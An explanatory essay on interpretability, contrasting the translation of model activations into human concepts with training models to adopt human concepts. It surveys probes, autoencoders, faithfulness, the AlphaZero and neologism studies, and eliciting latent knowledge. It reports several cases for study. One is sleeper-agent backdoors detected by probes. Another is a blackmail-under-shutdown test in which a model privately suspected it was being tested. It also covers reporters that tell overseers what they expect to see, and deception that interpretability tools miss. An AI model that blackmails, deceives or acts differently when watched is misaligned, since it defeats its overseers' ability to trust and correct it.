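# Translating machine representations into human concepts instead of making models adopt them

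## Activations, concepts and what a faithful translation is

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as photographs or text, into outputs, such as labels or the next word of a sentence. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers. No programmer chose what these numbers mean, and people cannot read them directly. A network may also group things differently than people do, so that no ordinary word fits what it has learned.

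Engineers can train a network until its internal categories match human ones, or they can leave the network as it is and build a translator, a tool that maps its internal states to human terms. Some translators detect a single property, and others are language models that write a paragraph about a state. Their output is hard to check because the person reading it cannot read the internal state itself.

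### Activations and features

Much of this research concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, typically thousands of them, that the model holds at one layer and one token while it processes a text. In a transformer, the standard design, an activation is the sum of the token's initial list of numbers and everything the layers have added so far. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call such lists opaque to a human reader, although they carry rich information about what the model is computing. The target model is the model whose activations a translator describes.

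A network's activations may contain concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "A dog" and "the colour red" both qualify. A network may also consistently reuse a unit of information that people have no word for, and that would still be a concept. The survey describes research on such concepts as underdeveloped.

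An activation encodes a concept when some property of its numbers varies reliably with that concept. This property is called a feature, and it is often a direction. For example, the activation h can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and it may extend further along some direction φ the more strongly the model represents a dog. The dot product φ·h then measures the strength of the feature. The strongest version of this idea is that the whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with a weight α for each feature. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, not a law, because researchers have also found features with more complicated shapes. Single entries of h are a poor place to look for features, because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular but unproved explanation is that models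 pack more features into an activation than it has entries.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one chosen property, so it can't find concepts the researcher didn't think to test for. To build one for "dog", a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without dogs and fits a weight for each entry in the list of activations. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and classifies the input as "dog" if the total passes a threshold. High accuracy on new inputs suggests that the information is present in an easily readable form. To check that the probe can't simply fit any labels, careful researchers also train the same kind of probe on random labels, where it should do much worse.

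A sparse autoencoder doesn't need such a list of properties. It is a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the data. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, z holds the strength of each direction, and λ sets how heavily training penalises using many directions. This formula doesn't require the directions to mean anything to people. A person or a language model labels each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a label may capture only something that tends to accompany what the direction tracks.

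Newer translators describe an activation in free text instead of using a dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder, for instance, one language model writes the description and another tries to rebuild the activation from it.

### Changing the categories or describing them

Suppose an animal sanctuary trains a network to decide from photographs which animals can sleep outdoors in winter. The network learns to sort them by coat thickness, so it puts huskies and Arctic wolves in one group and greyhounds and Arabian wolves in the other. The keepers would have sorted the animals into dogs and wolves, but each of the network's groups contains both.

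In conformity training, the engineers would label the photographs "dog" or "wolf" and penalise the network during training until its internal categories matched. Concept bottleneck models, which route their predictions through a layer of human concepts, are one version of this. The keepers could then inspect the network in their own vocabulary, but it would be a different network, and perhaps worse at the job, because coat thickness matters more than species for surviving a cold night.

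Translation does not change the network. English has no single word for the first group, but a good translator would describe it as "animals with a dense winter coat, dogs and wolves alike". Other categories may need a long description or be impossible to describe, and then the translator will leave something out.

The case for conformity training rests largely on doubts about translation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing pushes a model to develop internal parts that a later explanation could describe correctly. They instead build human concepts into the model from the start. Their doubt is reasonable, but building in concepts doesn't guarantee that explanations will be correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned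 that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs to be verified. Their example was attention, whose weights seemed to show which words a model relied on until several studies cast doubt on that reading.

### Plausible, informative and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst case, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Asking people whether they approve of the explanation would not reveal the problem, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise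 a faithful explanation would not need one.

A description can also be informative, in that it teaches readers something new, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give another invented example, in which a system is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer. It instead highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and perform better at their task. The highlights help them judge whether an answer is correct but contain no information about how the model arrived at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a separate quality, with its own tests.

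The distinction applies to the newest translators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions of activations became more informative as training went on, and they state that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The increase in informativeness is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, which needs a separate test.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

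Even researchers who set plausibility aside use the word "faithful" for different things.

Some call a description faithful if each claim in it is true of the activation. Dingeto (2026) takes this view in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judging claims one at a time and explicitly leaving out whether they describe what the model goes on to compute.

Others require the description to name what causes the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and "sorry", and adds that the model uses the state to soften bad news. The link to those words may be enough to identify the state, but finding out whether it softens anything requires altering the state and observing the output.

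A third group judges faithfulness by prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They developed this test for models' explanations of their own answers, but it works equally well for a translator's output.

A description of an activation in the sanctuary's network can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a translator describes the activation for a photograph of a husky as "a northern breed, therefore fit to sleep outdoors", and the activation does encode the breed in a form that a probe can read. The claim about the breed is then true of the activation. A keeper who goes by breed will also usually predict the network's decision correctly, because northern breeds nearly always have thick coats. But the description is wrong about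 the cause, because the decision depends on the coat. The network would send a shaved husky indoors, even though its breed is the same.

The shaved husky also exposes a weakness in the predictive standard, because the result depends on which inputs one tests. The description passes on ordinary photographs but fails on photographs of shaved dogs. Even a description that names the right cause can fail. "The network relies on the coat" is correct, but a keeper who has only that sentence cannot tell how thick a coat has to be.

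*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, which was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top hundred on each list had only twelve in common. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the rest. The features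 that line up with the probe therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions a language model had just answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. A translator that reported the correct answer as present would have described the activation accurately, but its report would not have helped a reader predict what the model wrote.

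A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for parts of the image containing objects influenced the answer, though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the same parts, but these activations no longer influenced the answer. So when a probe fails to find information, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

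Some researchers measure both properties and call each of them faithfulness. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) lists the concepts that a model mentions when explaining its own answer, and scores the explanation by the share of those concepts that pass a check. One version checks whether the concept is detectable inside the model, and another checks whether it affects the answer. A reader who sees only the score could easily mistake one version for the other.

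An explanation may identify the right cause but describe it incompletely. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An engineer may perfectly predict how editing the variable changes the output, but anyone relying on the label will miss that gender was involved. In their terms, the explanation is causally faithful but not semantically faithful.

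In practice, each of these standards is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

### Relying on a translation to judge safety

The kind of faithfulness a safety reviewer needs depends on the decision at hand. For an alarm, it can be enough that the relevant information is present in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on models with a planted "sleeper" behaviour set off by a hidden trigger. Simple linear probes separated triggered inputs from normal ones with a score above 99%, where guessing gives 50%. The probes could serve as an alarm without evidence that the model used the direction they had found.

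Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's model Claude will resort to blackmail. Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also comes across compromising information about that engineer. In some runs Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor mentioned any suspicion of a test, but the translator's description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

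Even if that description is true of the activation, the reviewer still doesn't know whether Claude behaved well because of the suspicion. If it did, the good behaviour is little evidence of what Claude would do in a real office. It is stronger evidence if the suspicion was present but didn't affect the behaviour. To predict how Claude would act in a situation that looks real, the reviewer needs evidence from such situations. Šekrst and Geld add that a state that only tracks artificial wording or a benchmark's format could look much like a belief about being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its translator sometimes invents details. Researchers can catch invented details about the text by checking it, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

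The reason a model gives for one decision can also fail to predict what it does in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An overseer who had approved the model because of that principle would have approved a rule the model did not follow.

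A description of a model's activations can miss deception. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes these tools reveal a model's true thoughts will treat a description without any sign of deception as proof that there is none. Barez and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though there may be one in the other 70%.

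## The proposal that people and models keep different concepts and translate

Several researchers accept that people and models will go on sorting the world differently, and propose better communication between the two. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, starts from the problem of translating human wishes into a machine's terms. Been Kim of Google DeepMind starts from machine concepts that no person has had, and has worked with colleagues on teaching them to people.

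### Putting human wishes into a machine's terms

Computing power and information keep getting cheaper, and Wentworth asks what software would be like if it had unlimited amounts of both. It would model the physical world accurately down to the molecules and could answer any question about it. It would not need the concept of a tree, which is a rough summary of a great many molecules, because it could predict better by tracking the molecules themselves. But people want things that they can state only in terms of trees, rocks and other people. Someone has to translate between the two kinds of description, and Wentworth considers this translation the central problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

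The argument's premises are that a very capable machine's categories need not match ours and that we can state our wishes only in our own categories. Real systems have limited computing power, so they will use summaries too, as Wentworth concedes. Those summaries make translation easier only to the extent that they resemble human ones, and Wentworth sees no reason to expect more resemblance than the structure of the world imposes on both.

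Wentworth expects that AI will eventually do the translating, which leads to a circular problem. If a Korean speaker doesn't know that there is a language to learn, pointing at trees and saying "tree" teaches them little English until somebody has conveyed, in Korean, "please learn this language". Similarly, a machine that learns from examples needs some rule for extending them to new cases, and the rule people have in mind is itself a human idea that needs translating. Rewarding good translations doesn't help either unless someone can already recognise them.

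One way to check translations without a bilingual judge is to have one group translate a text from English to Korean, have another translate the result back, and reward both if the final text matches the original. With AI systems, the first system might carry out a person's instructions in a simulated world while the second watches and reports what the instructions were. But they could earn the reward every time if the first system wrote the instructions down somewhere and the second copied them.

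Critics of Wentworth's view doubt that the first translation has to be so good. If a rough one prevents 95% of failures, people can watch the system, switch it off when something goes wrong and improve the translation. Wentworth replies that the remaining failures are the rare ones, which testing seldom finds, so there will be few examples to learn from. The sanctuary keeper who relies on breed, for instance, would have no reason to doubt that rule until a shaved husky arrived.

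### Concepts that only one side has

In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim draws two overlapping circles, H for the concepts that people have and M for those that machines have. The part of M outside H, M − H, contains the concepts that only machines have. Kim's example is the 37th move of a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players still discuss the move. They may be able to explain it in hindsight, over pages of detail, but they don't know how to apply the idea behind it to other games.

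Kim compares the gap to one between human cultures. The Korean word "jeong" means a non-romantic affection that is more than liking but less than love and grows only with time. Kim argues that a foreigner would have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it fully. Machines have even less in common with people than people from different cultures have with each other, so Kim expects a wider gap. Kim wants interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) to enlarge H by teaching people new concepts.

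There is good evidence for the overlap. The chess program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, with no human games and no reward for human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its activations.

The evidence for a large M − H is less direct. Kim cites the failures of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In 2018 Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless, but the maps looked almost the same as before. Later work proved that a broad family of these methods can do no better than guessing at whether the output depends on a given feature. Kim blames researchers' habit of pretending that M equals H, which led them to look for explanations in pixels because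 people can see pixels. But these failures are little evidence about the size of M − H, because a method that gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one would fail even if all of the network's concepts were human. Kim also offers a simpler diagnosis, that researchers had no measurable goal and so didn't notice for years that they weren't making progress.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues against expecting human and machine concepts to merge as models improve. The gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, it argues, but will probably widen as machines overtake them. It also points out that a meaningless change of one word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, in ways nobody can yet reason about. This sensitivity to wording is a fact about existing models, but the prediction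 of a widening gap is weaker than it looks, because a program can beat people at a game by searching further ahead with concepts people already have.

### New words, and readers who learn

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, and suspect that even those that seem shared would differ on close inspection. They ask researchers to coin neologisms, new words that name machine concepts for people or human concepts for machines.

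The main reason Hewitt and colleagues give is practical. People without a word for "house" could still describe one, but they would have to do so every time, and they could not form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word also needs the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while a word as broad as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think interpretability researchers face the same choice. A complete record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to understand, and a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to let anyone predict or control what the program does.

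New words also help keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches a human one. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept sentiment_M, with an M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment, though the label doesn't show how. They acknowledge that neologisms don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and propose to judge a new word by whether it helps people and models communicate something useful. Suppose good_M stands for a model's own idea of a good answer, which matches the human idea except that it favours long answers. A user could then ask for an answer that is good_M but short, and check whether the result is both good and short.

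In *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Kola Ayonrinde (2025) argues that a good explanation is faithful to the model, understandable to the person receiving it and effectively communicated, and that researchers studying models' internal mechanisms have focused mostly on the first of these. Ayonrinde proposes "Concept Enrichment", using a model's representations to teach people new concepts, which puts more of the burden on the person receiving the explanation. One form of it, Pre-Explanation Learning, teaches people before giving them the explanation. Another, Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, is named after Socrates' method of teaching by questions. Concept Enrichment assumes that the network contains something to teach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing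 that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

Faithfulness is still a problem, even if Ayonrinde's complaint is right. For example, the training of natural language autoencoders doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. A reader who has worked hard to learn a model's supposed concept from an unfaithful explanation is worse off than one who never tried.

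Translation is compatible with a requirement that seems opposed to it, that a model and its user agree on what their shared concepts mean. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires this agreement for every concept in the vocabulary they use, to prevent ambiguity. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) similarly argues that communication becomes difficult unless both sides give concepts with the same name the same or nearly the same meaning. Two people can agree on every word they exchange while each knows many words the other doesn't, and a successful neologism would be one more word they agree on. The dispute is over how to reach agreement. Conformity training changes the model, whereas Kim, Hewitt and Ayonrinde would rather change the vocabulary or the reader.

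### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess champions

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues tried to find concepts in M − H and teach them to people. Chess suited the experiment because it has an objective measure of skill and it is clear who the best human players are.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations, and that AlphaZero prefers a line because the concept is more strongly present in it. Let h⁺ₜ be the activation t moves into the preferred line and h⁻ₜ the activation at the same point in an inferior line.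 They searched for a v that makes v·h⁺ₜ higher than v·h⁻ₜ at every step. They compared the preferred line with several inferior ones that branched off at different moves. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Because many directions can satisfy these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours directions with few non-zero entries.

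This procedure doesn't need human labels, but it produces many directions that are useless or already familiar. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, whose playing strength differed by 75 Elo points, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts for teachability. For each concept, they collected positions in which the direction v again separated the preferred line from an inferior one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Copies of the student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

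The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted from each collection a set of basic directions that make up its activations. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error for every k they tried, and 27.1% of the remaining candidates failed. "Novel" here means better represented in AlphaZero's games than in a sample of human games, with AlphaZero's network encoding both. A grandmaster might still know an idea that rarely appears in games. The two collections also differed only modestly overall. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857.

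Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

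| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but with eight rises, three ties and two falls, each a whole number of puzzles, it must be at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published figure implies.

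Even if the gain is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. They may only have learned that these puzzles have strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for surprising ideas. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The researchers ran that comparison on the AI student, and the result gives some reason for caution, because training on a concept's positions also improved the student's play on random ones. Each grandmaster also received a different set of concepts, so the result for any one concept comes from one person and a handful of puzzles. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

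In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king vulnerable, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

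Schut and colleagues describe the concept partly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends and improving the placement of one's own pieces. They warn that this description may not fully capture the concept, and acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the example positions have in common for AlphaZero. Their study tested whether people can learn a machine's concept from examples, measured by how well they then predicted its moves. It did not test whether a description was true of AlphaZero's activations or of the computation behind its moves.

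### Teaching a model a new word

In the chess study, people learned from a machine. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new words and then asked it what the words meant.

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers added a new token with its own embedding and put it into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. They paired each request with a preferred answer that showed the concept and a rejected one typical of the model's normal behaviour. Training adjusted the new embedding E_w to minimise the average loss L(x, y_c, y_r) over all examples, where x is the request, y_c the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes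 more probable, both in itself and relative to the rejected one. Everything else in the model stayed frozen, so a user who leaves out the new token gets exactly the original model.

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The concepts included short answers, flattery, refusals and deliberately wrong answers. Each word started from the embedding of an unrelated word, and training used 2,100 examples based on 700 questions. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each word closed on 100 new questions. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap. The word for long answers closed 36%, and the other six each closed at least 95%.

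The training examples contained no definitions, so the researchers could ask Gemma what each word meant. They used twelve questions, including one about what kind of responses the word describes. For the wrong-answer word, one reply described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed each set of replies into one description.

A model can make up a definition, so Hewitt and colleagues devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, almost as much as the new words themselves. Single synonyms suggested by the model did much worse, and even the best one for each concept closed only 39% on average.

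The check also uncovered descriptions that work on machines but would mislead a person. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for it. They took this for a failure until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A person reading "lack" would probably not guess that it means "brief", even though it passes the plug-in test. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym.

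Plug-in evaluation therefore measures whether a description has the right effect on a model, which it can have without being true of the model's activations or computation. It can even describe the wrong behaviour. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, but it was an instruction to reply with random words, random strings of characters, misspellings or refusals. Gibberish scores as a wrong answer, but it differs from an ordinary wrong answer, such as the wrong capital for a country, and a reader would want to know which kind the word produces.

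Some of the descriptions may not come from Gemma's understanding of the word. One word made Gemma use "like" unusually often, and the description of that word closed 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini sometimes noticed this habit in Gemma's replies and reported it. Gemini would then be describing behaviour that anyone could observe without Gemma's help. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the work, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

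Most of these words also carry human concepts into the model, which is the easier direction to check. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried the other direction, from model to human. They had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, and trained a word, good_M, on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for "extremely good_M" answers produced effusive, richly worded text that the model scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Requests for "extremely not good_M" answers averaged 3.2, and the paper's example is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe because it might be unsafe. These requests worked even though training had never paired good_M with "not", so the model could combine the new word with ordinary language. The result also hints at how the model judges answers, since it often gave refusals its lowest scores. But the difference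 in scores is small, and the researchers worked out what good_M means by reading the answers, which they could have done without a new word.

### Whether the argument needs concepts that no phrase can express

Some arguments for translation suggest that certain machine concepts lie beyond human language. Schut and colleagues write that a truly novel concept may need a new term, because existing words are tied to existing ideas. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise says that interpretability research may uncover structure that people have no words for.

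The argument doesn't need so strong a claim. Hewitt and colleagues grant that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, if at great length, and they base their case on how inconvenient that would be. A concept can lack a word and still be expressible, as the sanctuary network's thick-coated group shows. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a sound translation as a mapping between symbols that preserves the concept, so that both symbols apply to the same objects, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. The definition sets no limit on length, so a ten-page description is a sound translation if it applies to exactly the same objects as the symbol it translates.

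The chess concepts seem to be the kind that need a long description. Schut and colleagues found that they often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual human rules, such as giving up a queen for an advantage that appears only many moves later. The researchers didn't manage to write down when such exceptions apply, but a more patient author might.

There may still be concepts that people can learn but cannot put into words. Most people recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. If a machine's concept is like that, the best translation may be a set of well-chosen examples, which is what the grandmasters received. A translator that can only write text might therefore fail to convey a concept that people can learn.

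Someone who favours conformity training can object that if existing words don't match the model's concept exactly, any translation into them leaves something out, and a reader who sees only the translation can't tell what. The objection is right about short descriptions. A safety reviewer who receives a long report will probably rely on a summary, which may omit the exception that matters. Kim and Ayonrinde answer that people can learn new words. Non-Koreans can learn what jeong means, and chess students learn what a "fork" is by seeing a few.

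Learning a new word takes examples, though, and the examples may fit more than one meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. If every cheerful text a researcher examines is about holidays, those texts can't show whether a feature tracks cheerfulness or holidays. The "lack" experiment had this problem. The researchers thought of their training answers as single sentences, but the answers were also terse. According to Hewitt's summary, asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone as "lack" or the trained word, so in that respect the odd synonym described the new word better than the researchers' own label. More examples help only if they separate the possible meanings, and formal results show that a translation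 can fit all the available data and still be wrong.

Human learners also have limits. Hewitt and colleagues adopt the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn what lies just beyond their present understanding, so they regard world champions as the right pupils for AlphaZero. Even the champions improved on only eight of the 13 concepts, though all 13 had passed a filter for teachability. A regulator or a company's safety team may be much further from understanding a model's concepts than a world champion is from understanding AlphaZero's.

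Training a model to adopt human concepts can also lose information. A network forced to sort animals by species, for example, may stop tracking their coats. But when a translation leaves out a detail, the detail remains in the network, and a better translation might recover it.

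## Why a translation can fit all the data and still be wrong

People can check a translator against known answers only in cases they already understand. A translator may get all of those right and fail on the rest. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that studies AI safety, published a thought experiment about this. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to the translation problem that Wentworth considers central.

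### The diamond and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor that takes the footage so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such footage. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond after a theft, and the footage would look fine either way.

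To predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor needs some internal record of the hacking. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They consider eliciting it with a reporter, an extra part of the network that translates the predictor's internal computations into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter's training data would come from easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell from the footage exactly what happened. Some would include tampering, but only of an obvious kind.

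To work out what this training could produce, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show what depends on what. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. People have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the points for the diamond and picks the matching human value. Another, the human simulator, ignores the predictor's variables and uses only the actions and the footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

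| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief hacks the camera undetectably and takes it | Gone | Still there | No reliable label |

The two reporters agree wherever there is a reliable label, so they have the same training loss, which therefore can't determine which one training will find. More examples don't help if they all come from cases that people can judge. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), warns that searching for an arbitrary mapping between the two Bayes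 nets may produce the human simulator. The problem affects all training that judges a reporter only by its answers, since two reporters that give the same answers in training earn the same reward.

Real networks probably don't reason with a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reply that they want a method that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a method. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier. Their argument shows that this training can produce the wrong reporter, but not that it usually will. They even find it plausible that the training would produce the right one, because the predictor has already inferred what happened, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

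The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and one proposal was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that produce identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, whereas the direct translator can tell them apart. But a sensitive reporter can still be inaccurate. A reporter that swapped "still there" and "gone" only in the cases people can't judge would be as sensitive as the direct translator but wrong in all of those cases.

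### Swapping the labels

The main training of a natural language autoencoder also fails to detect exchanged labels, even though it seems to test each description against the model itself rather than against human answers. It compares each activation with a reconstruction made from the description alone.

Let V be the verbalizer, which turns an activation h into a description V(h), and let R be the reconstructor, which turns a description back into an activation. Training tries to minimise the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖². Now take any one-to-one swap p, a rule that exchanges descriptions for one another without ever giving two of them the same replacement. Its inverse, p⁻¹, undoes the exchange. Build a new verbalizer V′ that applies p to whatever V writes, and a new reconstructor R′ that applies p⁻¹ to whatever it reads and then does what R does. For every activation h,

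R′(V′(h)) = R(p⁻¹(p(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as the old pair did, so it has the same error. The calculation does not depend on whether the descriptions are true.

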